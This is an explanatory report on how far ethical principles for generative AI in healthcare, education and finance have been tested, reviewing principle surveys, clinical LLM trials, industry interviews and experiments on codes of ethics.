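# Testing whether ethical principles for generative AI work in healthcare, education and finance

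## What the ethical principles say and what it means to test them

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video, in response to a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released to the public in late 2022, use large language models (LLMs), which generate text. Before then, institutions used AI mainly to score or sort things, such as loan applications and medical scans. An LLM writes free-form answers to open-ended requests, and it can state something false in fluent, confident prose. Clinicians now use LLMs to draft notes and replies to patients, students use them as tutors, and banks use them to answer customers.

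Governments, companies and professional bodies have published ethical principles for AI. A principle here is a general value, such as fairness or transparency, that people should respect when they build or use AI. Hundreds of documents now contain such principles, but there are far fewer studies of whether adopting them changes what people do or prevents harm.

That gap matters most in high-stakes settings, where mistakes can seriously harm people who can't easily spot them. A patient may take the wrong dose, a student may lose a university place over an unfair mark, or a bank may wrongly refuse a family a mortgage. The people affected seldom see how the AI reached its answer and have to trust a professional or an institution to have checked it.

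The EU's AI Act draws a similar line by regulating systems according to the risks they pose. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025), it already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The high-risk systems listed in the text published in 2024 include software that decides school admissions or marks students' work, software that judges a person's creditworthiness, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A chatbot that explains algebra or tidies up a clinic note may fall outside this category, but its errors can still hurt students or patients.

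### The lists of principles

In a much-cited survey published three years before ChatGPT's release, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity appeared in fewer documents, with solidarity in only six.

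The counts overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues grouped everything from explainable models to plain disclosure under transparency, and the bodies that wanted disclosure differed over whether it should cover source code, the use of data, a system's limits or investments in AI.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries, more than double the earlier sample. It grouped similar ideas into 17 principles: accountability, beneficence and non-maleficence, children's rights, dignity and human rights, diversity and inclusion, freedom and autonomy, education, human-centredness, intellectual property, fairness, labour rights, cooperation and open source, privacy, reliability and safety, sustainability, transparency, and truthfulness. Here too, documents use the same word for different requirements. The Internet Society tied fairness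 to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while the AI Forum of New Zealand required only that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A lender's chatbot could easily meet the New Zealand standard without meeting the Internet Society's.

Of the 200 documents, 96% set out norms, but only 2% included practical ways to carry them out, such as self-assessment surveys or code for reducing bias in a model.

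Almost two-thirds of those documents date from 2017 to 2019, so they contain little about machines that write. To see what generative AI adds, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2025), in *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 27 articles that list principles or ethical issues for it, and compared them with the eleven headings from 2019. The older principles all survived, with more attention to privacy and avoiding harm and somewhat less to transparency. Six principles did not fit under the old headings:

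- respect for intellectual property: protecting creators' rights over their original works, with attribution and payment
- truthfulness: representing facts accurately
- robustness: performing well across varied situations, including unexpected inputs
- recognition of malicious uses: anticipating and preventing misuse
- sociocultural responsibility: taking account of effects on culture, jobs and the distribution of power
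- human-centric design: putting users' needs and well-being first, which includes guarding against dependence on the tool

Laine and colleagues use "new" for issues that are more prominent with generative AI, and two of these, truthfulness and intellectual property, were already among the 17 principles listed by Corrêa and colleagues. The two groups treat intellectual property differently, though. Corrêa and colleagues define it as rights over AI products and what they generate, while Laine and colleagues are mostly concerned with the writers and artists whose work a model may copy. Laine and colleagues also warn that principles can conflict, since openness about how a system works may expose private data.

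Some lists serve a single sector. *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) proposes nine principles for healthcare under the acronym GREAT PLEA: governability, reliability, equity, accountability, traceability, privacy, lawfulness, empathy and autonomy. It adapts six from the US Department of Defense and NATO, arguing that soldiers and clinicians both make quick decisions about life and death, and adds privacy, empathy and autonomy for medicine. Some definitions are fairly concrete. Governability, for instance, includes people's ability to switch off a faulty system, ideally without disrupting patient care. This matters because many hospitals may run the same system and share its errors.

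GREAT PLEA is only a proposal. Oniani and colleagues did not trial it, and they placed enforcement, including methods of evaluation, outside the scope of their work. This lack of testing is common. Of the 673 studies in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review of ethical principles in medical AI, 44 developed a specific clinical application, and none of them had put it into clinicians' routine work.

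### From principle to guideline to safeguard

Human oversight shows how much work it takes to make a principle testable. It means that a person reviews what the AI produces and can change or reject it. Most lists include the idea, though often under another name. Corrêa and colleagues cite an earlier count by Fjeld and colleagues, which found human control of technology in 69% of 36 documents. Corrêa and colleagues' own list puts it mainly under freedom and autonomy, and GREAT PLEA puts it under governability.

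One principle might be that people should keep meaningful control over AI in patient care. This is too general for an observer on a ward to tell whether staff are following it. A guideline turns the principle into an instruction to particular people, such as "A clinician must review every AI-drafted discharge note before it enters the patient's record." An observer can tell when someone breaks this rule because it specifies who must do what, and when. A safeguard is a feature or procedure that carries out the guideline, such as a screen that shows the draft beside the patient's test results and drug chart, and keeps the draft out of the record until a clinician signs.

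Each step from principle to practice involves a choice that the principle leaves open. Another hospital could apply the principle of human oversight by having a senior doctor check one note in ten. A third could keep the rule about reviewing every note but replace the side-by-side screen with a single "approve" button. If patients fare no better with the button, the hospital has learnt something about that design but little about the value of human oversight, so it would be wrong to report the result as a failure of the principle.

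This kind of review is already everyday practice. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, 35 studies concern LLM-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians in the live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, includes a result where human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result doesn't show whether patients did better.

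### Three questions

Someone who claims that an ethical principle "works" may be claiming any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A conformity test checks whether a system conforms to a principle by examining the system itself, usually its outputs, regardless of their effect on people. For example, testers can ask a model a thousand questions and count the false answers, or try to file a draft without a signature and see whether the software accepts it.

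To learn whether people follow the guideline, testers have to look at what staff do, not just at the system. They can check usage logs, observe staff, or compare drafts with the final versions.

Testing whether a principle improves outcomes means comparing what happens to the people it is meant to protect with what would have happened to them without the guideline.

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule about discharge notes. Testers try 500 times to file an unsigned draft and the software blocks every attempt, so the system conforms. Logs for the next three months show that doctors opened and signed every note, so people follow the guideline as written. The hospital then compares its results with those of similar wards where doctors use the same software but review drafts only when they see fit. In both groups, the same share of patients return to hospital because of a wrong or missing instruction.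 The rule has not improved outcomes, but an auditor who checked only the signatures would have reported that it succeeded.

The case is invented, but it illustrates a familiar problem that researchers call over-reliance, in which people accept AI output they should have rejected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, includes reports that time pressure and automation bias (a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion) make clinicians more likely to let errors through, and that non-specialists and junior doctors may be at greater risk.

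*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small evaluation of Y-KNOT-EDN, an LLM tool, in which six physicians wrote emergency discharge notes from the tool's drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in. Their signatures alone would not have shown this difference. The audit also found six omissions, which are harder to catch because the reader has to notice what isn't there. These may have been minor, since the physicians left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote the same notes by hand.

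### Basic terms of an experiment

The outcome question is the hardest to answer, and the answers use terms that need some explaining. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, provide real figures from a trial in Kenya of an LLM that gave advice inside the electronic medical record at 16 clinics. They tested a tool rather than an ethical guideline, but the same logic applies to testing a guideline.

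A comparison group is the set of people or sites that go without whatever is being tested. In Kenya, 52 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) worked with the LLM and 51 worked without it. If the researchers had watched only the 52, they could not have separated the tool's effect from that of a mild season or a new drug supply.

Random assignment means chance decides who goes into which group. If officers had chosen whether to use the LLM, the keener or more skilled ones might have volunteered, and their patients might have done better even without it. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including unmeasured ones, and does so more reliably in larger groups.

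The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group. The odds of failure are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not, which gives 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with the LLM and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it. The odds ratio is the odds with the LLM divided by the odds without it. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the LLM.

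The raw figures give a ratio slightly above 1, but Agweyu and colleagues report 0.77, which accounts for the clinic and officer each patient saw. This adjustment can matter a good deal because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the LLM group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The raw totals therefore mix differences between clinics with the effect of the tool.

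A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. The usual 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.77 ran from 0.55 to 1.08. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Informally, the Kenyan data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. Since the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the trial showed neither that the LLM prevents treatment failure nor that it has no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

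The clinical notes did improve. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge a note comprehensive when the officer had used the LLM (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.24 to 2.27). But better notes are an intermediate outcome rather than the outcome that matters.

The trial found no benefit to patients, but officers often didn't follow the LLM's advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial therefore can't show how much patients would gain if officers acted on all the good advice.

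Usability is how easily people can apply a guideline or tool, while effectiveness is how far using it causes the intended result in a given setting. The six emergency physicians rated their note-writing tool highly for coherence and for saving time. Those ratings are evidence of usability, but they don't show whether patients were safer. Engineers may likewise find a fairness checklist easy to use even if it changes nothing they build. Effectiveness is harder to measure, and *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), a review of publications about tools for responsible development, found that the field had concentrated on usability rather than on whether the tools change development practices and outcomes.

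## Why the principles have gone largely untested

The field's preference for usability studies was well established before generative AI became widely used. In late 2022, Glen Berman, Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio searched for "responsible AI tools", meaning practical aids for dealing with ethical problems in AI development, such as checklists, workshop guides, templates for documenting a dataset and software for measuring bias. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, they listed 243 tools, removed those that did not fit their definition, and picked 27 for variety, along with 37 publications about them. They left out high-level principles, so their sample contains only practical tools, which should be the easiest part of the field to test.

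Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported early results for workshop guides, one from a classroom and the other from a series of pilot workshops. A third claimed that its guide affected society because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth noted only that measures focused on users capture just part of what makes a project succeed.

Most of the other evaluations were small and qualitative. Evaluators often recruited participants through their own networks, from one large technology firm or from computer science courses, and gave them public datasets, such as US census records from 1994. In one study, each participant played the role of a team's decision-maker and received a notebook of analysis supposedly done by a colleague. No participant had to persuade a manager to delay a launch, though doing so may well determine whether a tool changes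 a product.

Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth, searched only in English and could see only what companies and researchers had published, so their figure of four in 37 is not a rate for the whole field.

Later reviews address somewhat different questions, but none suggests that the gap has closed. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, analysed a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. By July 2025 it held 938 tools, including 24 certification schemes or quality marks. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The catalogue records each tool's purpose and, for the quality marks, the promised benefits, but it can't show whether anyone received them. Papademas and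 colleagues take the abundance of fairness and transparency tools as a sign that people are putting principles into practice, but the number of tools available is weak evidence that people use them, let alone that the tools work.

For their review of generative AI, *A Systematic Literature Review on Ethical Framework for Adoption*, Arista, Ismail and colleagues searched nine databases in May 2024. They report keeping 23 studies out of 712 records, although their table adds up to 21. The main weaknesses they found included a lack of empirical evidence and of ways to measure success. Their search covered only work from 2023 onwards, so researchers had less than 18 months to run and publish longer studies.

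The largest of these reviews, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies published up to August 2025 on the people who build AI. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included a controlled experiment. The review does find progress at companies. Before 2022, many developers had never heard of the software toolkits for checking fairness, whereas studies since 2023 describe teams that use them routinely. But in one 2023 study it describes, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and then picked some to justify their model.

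### Vague words and rival definitions

A test needs a possible result that would count as failure, and "AI should be fair" doesn't specify one. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, a scoping review, puts abstraction first among five reasons why guidelines fail to affect what developers do.

Practitioners seem to cope with vague principles by concentrating on those the law has already made specific. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91% thought it very important to design AI ethically, but for many this meant little more than complying with data protection rules. They recognised privacy and security most often, at 41%, compared with 7% for autonomy and solidarity. While 13% had used design specifications that covered ethics, 28% said they would find them useful. The sample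 was small and recruited partly by word of mouth, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Making a principle more precise exposes disagreements. In lending, for example, one common measure of fairness, disparate impact, compares the share of each group that gets a loan. Another, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison but counts only people who would repay the loan.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 120 people. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. But it approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so it does badly on disparate impact. To approve 60% of each group, it would have to turn away 20 people who would repay and lend to 20 who would not. Whether the lender's original decisions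 were fair depends on which definition of fairness people accept, and more data about the decisions won't settle that. According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand the difference between these two measures.

Generative AI makes measurement harder still, because its output varies so much and it is often unclear which groups a given reply affects. Arista and colleagues note that standard accuracy scores are difficult to apply to such output and may not match human judgement. Researchers who want to test a tool's effect on development, and not only the output, have even less to build on. When Berman and colleagues wrote, the field had not agreed on a set of measures for changes in development practice or in outcomes, or on what a comparison group would look like.

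### Principles that conflict

Even a clear, agreed measure covers only one principle. When a system's openness exposes private data, it passes a test of transparency but fails a test of privacy. To reach an overall verdict, someone has to decide beforehand how much of one to give up for the other.

The published frameworks rarely help people decide how much weight to give each principle. In their review, Arista and colleagues found several sources that recommend weighing principles according to risk, but no specific proposal for how to do it.

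Conflicts between principles can also make testing harder. To find out whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group than another, a company must know, or at least estimate, which users belong to which group. But in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a Stanford University policy brief, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) warn that a law requiring every platform to collect users' demographic information could make matters worse.

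### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medicine has vague principles too. Its four classic ones are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and they also pull against each other. In 2019 the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt pointed out that lists of AI principles had come to resemble these four, and argued that they would be unlikely to work as well for AI because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

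- **A common aim.** Doctors share the goal of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers answer to employers, whose interests may differ from those of users.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has built up norms of good conduct over centuries. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
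- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and other established ways to turn a principle into a decision about a case.
- **Accountability.** A regulator can take away a doctor's licence. Most AI developers have no licence to lose.

The lack of accountability helps explain the lack of tests, because a company that faces no penalty for ignoring a principle has little reason to pay for proof that it works. But Mittelstadt's comparison applies mainly to the people who build AI. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note still has a doctor's duties and can lose their licence. A hospital may therefore find it easier to enforce and test a guideline for its own clinicians than one for its software supplier.

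Luke Munn, another critic, went further and called AI ethics principles useless. He argued that they are meaningless because people dispute them or can't apply them, isolated because the industry and the courses that train its staff largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also thought they did harm by drawing money and effort away from more effective work. Papademas and colleagues see some support for his point about education in the OECD catalogue, where training materials were the least common type of tool.

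Munn gives good reasons to expect the principles to have weak effects. But calling them "useless" is a claim about outcomes, and apart from a few experiments with codes of ethics, hardly anyone has compared people who adopted a principle with people who didn't.

### Incentives inside companies

Interviews with staff show how commercial pressure works against testing. For the Stanford research, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics, many of them current or former employees of technology companies' responsible-AI teams. They report that ethics work usually depended on individuals who had no authority over engineers and product managers and so had to persuade them. Ethics reviews often came just before a launch, when changes were most disruptive, and product managers tended to see the reviews as a threat to the schedule or revenue. Frequent reorganisations also broke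 up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

Companies also asked for evidence that hardly anyone could produce. If an ethics recommendation might lower a performance measure, such as how long people use a product, its supporters needed overwhelming figures to get it accepted. Yet measures of ethics or fairness were scarce, partly because companies had not set up their data systems to produce them. Staff could not get ethics prioritized without figures, so they were unlikely to get the time and money to collect any. One interviewee said that "quarterly goals will get in the way", however much people want to do a good job.

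This was a small group, and ethics staff may judge their employers more harshly than product managers would. However, more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues read also mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other development. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip-making and research who could readily name risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair decisions. Many of them still lacked the authority, incentives or support to address these risks.

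Organisations that merely use generative AI have a more basic problem because they may not know what their staff do with it. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the training company Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their organisations help people use it responsibly. *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (Checkpoint eLearning, 2026) reports that these leaders found it hard to see how individuals used AI, and that some recognised their organisations had no clear way to check. Many interviews also touched on how little training staff received in thinking critically about AI output. A bank in this position could not tell whether employees were following its guideline, let alone whether the guideline protected customers.

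Surveys in which companies assess themselves can give a more favourable impression. The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 915 executives and reports that many companies see clear financial benefits from responsible AI. However, the executives were judging their own programmes, and IBM sells AI and software for governing it. Even accurate answers would not show that the ethics work caused the profits, because a company that is already doing well may have more money to spend on ethics.

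The same caution applies to surveys by researchers with no commercial interest. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. Managers and requirements analysts tended to report doing more than others to build ethical guidelines into development. Such answers help show what people in different jobs know and believe, but people can easily overstate how well they follow a rule they approve of.

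Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) report in *Sceptical by design* that 75% of organisations have a policy on AI use, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

### Secrecy

Outside researchers could run the tests that companies don't, but they first need access to the companies. Companies guard their development processes from competitors, so most research on AI governance has looked at laws and company policies, which are easier to study than a development team's daily work.

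One way round this is for an employee to do the research. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. They condensed the parts of the EU's AI Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. The team then held a workshop to compare these with its current practice, suggest ways to meet them and decide which to tackle first. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the workshop, and followed what happened to three of the requirements.

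Developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They tended to see requirements meant for verification as box-ticking. This is a problem for anyone who later wants to test a principle, because they often need the records kept for verification as evidence.

A researcher employed by the company gains access but loses some independence. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos brought in an outside researcher to help run the workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos, who did not work for the company, reviewed the methods. But the study covered only one small company, whose products don't count as high-risk under the Act, and it had no comparison group.

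Secrecy also makes it hard to know how much testing has been done. A large AI company may have compared teams with and without an ethics checklist and kept the results to itself. Hospitals, schools and banks would then be unable to use those results when deciding whether to adopt the checklist.

### Models that change faster than studies finish

Research on AI dates quickly, and the systems it describes may be a generation or more behind by the time it comes out. Berman and colleagues finished their search for tools in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and published in May 2024. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025 and published their review a year later.

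Changes to AI models disrupt experiments more than reviews, because experiments usually assume that what they are testing stays the same throughout, and a supplier can update a model halfway through a trial. The tools meant to make AI more responsible are often software too, and their developers keep revising them.

This is a real obstacle, but other fields have dealt with similar ones. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials while policies change, pupils move between classes and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education funds the What Works Clearinghouse to judge the quality of such studies and collect the results. A guideline may also outlast the model it was written for. The rule about reviewing discharge notes makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's, although researchers would have to check whether clinicians review less carefully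 as the drafts improve.

### The case for principles without measured effects

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the popular metaphor of a gap between principles and practice that needs a bridge. The metaphor implies that principles and practices are separate and fixed, and that people move in a straight line from one to the other. In fieldwork with three startups that were working on their principles, Ruster and Davis found that principles and practices were intertwined and that the values behind them changed with time and circumstances.

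If this is typical, a study that compares a company before and after it adopts a principle could mislead, because the company may have changed the principle to suit what it was already doing, and there may be no clear date of adoption. But the fieldwork covered only three organisations, all actively engaged with the subject, and it concerned how people work with principles, so it does not show that customers or the public were better off. A before-and-after comparison is also less likely to mislead for a specific guideline with a start date, such as a rule that staff must check every AI-written reply to a customer.

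Another defence is that principles have much of their effect through law and public debate. They give people shared terms for objecting to a system and give legislators a starting point. Transparency and human oversight were on the voluntary lists for years before the EU's AI Act made both legal duties for high-risk systems.

Some evidence suggests that public rules and principles influence what developers pay attention to. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, European practitioners often said they knew about privacy and security because of the EU's data protection law, and Australian practitioners said they knew about AI ethics because of principles published by their government. The Australian case is stronger evidence because those principles are voluntary. Still, it shows awareness rather than changed behaviour, and it relies on self-reports.

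This defence is plausible, and the lack of trials does not count against it, but it would be very hard to test. A law takes effect at the same time for every company it covers, so there is no obvious comparison group, and nobody can rerun the past ten years without the debate about fairness. Individual rules that come from that debate are easier to study, because a hospital or bank can introduce one at some sites before others.

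## What experiments show about codes and frameworks

Only a few researchers in the field have given an ethical code or prompt to some people, withheld it from others, and compared their decisions. In most of these experiments, participants read a vignette, which is a short description of a dilemma, and say what they would do. The experiments mostly test general codes of ethics rather than AI principles, but an AI guideline that relies on staff reading it and taking it seriously would have to work in much the same way.

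### Codes that people only read

In 1972, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics for computing. The ACM presents the current version as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience.

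Participants filled in an online questionnaire that asked them to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They were randomly assigned one of two descriptions of the company. 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

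Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Seven came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from a 1998 study of business students. In one vignette, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work to finish the job.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result didn't change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't track this for the professionals, some of whom may have barely looked at the code.

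In some vignettes, most professionals chose the ethical option even without the code, so it could not have improved their answers much. For example, about 84% chose to stay late instead of taking the data home, with or without the code. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't have it (38%). The code could have improved these answers much more, but there was no sign that it did. In the same questionnaire, 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

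The comparison group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general reminder. It could not show whether the reminder alone made people more careful.

*Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 225 IT students and professionals. The experimental group received a multimedia version of the same ACM code, and both groups then answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own morals. Again, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

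Results outside software development are more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, including the 1998 study whose method they adapted. Codes may therefore sometimes change what people say they would do.

### What the 2018 study could detect

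Other writers have cited the 2018 result as evidence that guidelines don't work. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for instance, cites it alongside other studies to support the idea that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. How well the result supports that idea depends on how small an effect the study could have detected.

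The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to find. "Likely" usually means 80% power: if the effect is real and of that size, the study would find it four times out of five. For a difference between two percentages, the approximate formula is:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of people who choose a given answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square root measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance.

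With groups of 49 and 56 professionals and answers split about evenly, the square root is 0.098. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.27, or 27 percentage points. If half of developers would normally mislead a customer, the code would have had to reduce that to about 23% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect. For the students, in groups of 29 and 34, the drop would have had to be about 35 points.

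These figures understate the minimum detectable effect because they treat each vignette as the only one tested. McNamara and colleagues used a standard correction for multiple tests, since a study that runs 11 tests at the 5% level has a good chance of at least one false positive. If the code affected only one of the 11 decisions, the correction would lower the threshold for that decision from 5% to about 0.45%, and the minimum detectable effect for professionals would rise to about 36 points.

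The largest gap among the professionals was in a vignette about intellectual property, where 35 of 49 people with the code chose the first option (71%), compared with 28 of 56 without it (50%). A 21-point shift in developers' decisions would be valuable to a company if it were in the right direction. Taken alone, this gap would pass the 5% threshold, since one this large would arise by chance roughly 2.5% of the time. But with 11 vignettes, the chance of at least one gap that unusual is about one in four if the answers are independent. It was therefore right to correct for multiple comparisons, but the correction leaves open whether the gap was luck or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

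Elsewhere the two groups answered almost identically, but the uncertainty was just as wide. In the vignette about honesty to a customer, 51% of professionals with the code and 48% of those without it chose the first option. The 95% confidence interval for that three-point gap runs from about −16 to +22 points.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that reading the code greatly changes decisions, but it can't rule out an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have 80% power to detect a 10-point difference on a single vignette. They could also detect smaller effects with the same sample by counting each person's ethical choices across all 11 vignettes, since a small shift in the same direction on every vignette is easier to see in the total. McNamara and colleagues tested the vignettes one at a time, and they acknowledge that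 a larger sample might have produced significant results.

The trial by Kluge Corrêa and colleagues narrows the range of possible effects somewhat. If its 225 participants were split evenly, it could detect a difference of about 19 percentage points on a single question with two possible answers, before any correction. Two null results are more persuasive than one, but neither rules out effects that an employer might well consider worthwhile.

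### Questions that people have to answer

One explanation for these results is that reading is too passive, and that an ethical prompt works better when people must use it while making a decision. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues call for tests of more active exposure, and many organisations already act on this idea by making staff work through a checklist or sign a declaration.

The best evidence on this concerns contemplation questions, which companies put in their codes of conduct to make employees stop and think. A typical one asks whether the company's reputation would suffer if the decision became public. *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations* (Baader, Egorov and colleagues, 2025) found that 44% of the very large companies it checked use such questions. The researchers then ran two preregistered vignette experiments. Both were incentivised, which makes them a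 little more realistic than a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

In the first experiment, with 1,986 people, participants in the treatment groups only saw the questions. Their decisions were no more ethical than those of other participants, whether the questions asked them to think about themselves, their peers or the company. This null result is much more informative than the one from 2018, because a comparison of two equal groups of 993 people could detect a difference of about six percentage points in a yes-or-no choice. Comparisons between kinds of question would be less sensitive.

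In the second experiment, with 1,322 people, Baader and colleagues required participants to write explicit answers to the questions. There was still no overall effect, but the results differed by moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to how people see themselves. Answering the questions led to marginally more ethical decisions among people with a strong moral identity and significantly fewer among those with a weak one.

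Baader and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments for what they already want to do. Someone inclined to cut corners may use the question about reputation to conclude that nobody will find out. If this is right, a compulsory question could do the most harm among the employees a company most wants to restrain. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because differences between subgroups are more likely than overall results to arise by chance, and the benefit for people with a strong moral identity was only marginal.

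Compulsory reflection also had little effect on people's moral opinions in the experiments reported in Cognitive Science Society's *Consequences and Convictions*. Participants gave their views on seven moral statements. A week later, they had to think briefly about the consequences of some of the issues before giving their views on all seven again, with the remaining statements serving as a comparison. The first experiment showed some signs of a shift towards more progressive views on the issues people had thought about, but overall the reflection neither changed views significantly nor brought participants closer to agreement. The experiments measured opinions rather than the quality of decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a prompt to reflect would help a developer or a nurse.

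On the present evidence, making people answer ethical questions does not improve their decisions on average, so the hypothesis fails in its simple form. However, Baader and colleagues didn't compare seeing and answering within a single experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the contrast. Nobody varied the timing either. Participants in all the vignette experiments saw the code or the questions shortly before they decided, whereas an employee may have read the company's code at an induction two years earlier. A reminder at the right moment might still work better than a document people have forgotten, even if it works no better than one they have just read.

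### Frameworks for designing a system

Using a design framework takes more work than answering a contemplation question. A team follows a series of steps, such as listing who might be harmed, which should lead it to build a different product. This is closer to how companies try to apply AI principles, but the experiments on design frameworks have weaker comparisons.

In a 2025 experiment by Guitton and colleagues, 48 people revised designs with the help of one of two frameworks, and raters judged the revised versions more responsible than the originals. This is encouraging because the raters assessed the work itself, not the participants' opinions of the framework. But people often improve their work when they return to it, because they notice what they missed and have had longer to think. If everyone used one framework or the other, the experiment can compare the two frameworks but can't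 show how much of the improvement came from using a framework rather than from making a second attempt.

Adding an arm in which people revise for the same length of time without a framework would solve the problem. Suppose raters score designs out of 10, and the average rises from 5 to 7 when people revise with a framework. If the average in the new arm also rises to 7, the framework has added nothing. If it rises only to 5.5, the framework accounts for 1.5 of the two points. Ideally, people in the new arm would also be told to make the design more responsible, since that instruction alone might cause much of the improvement. The raters shouldn't know which version came first or who used which framework.

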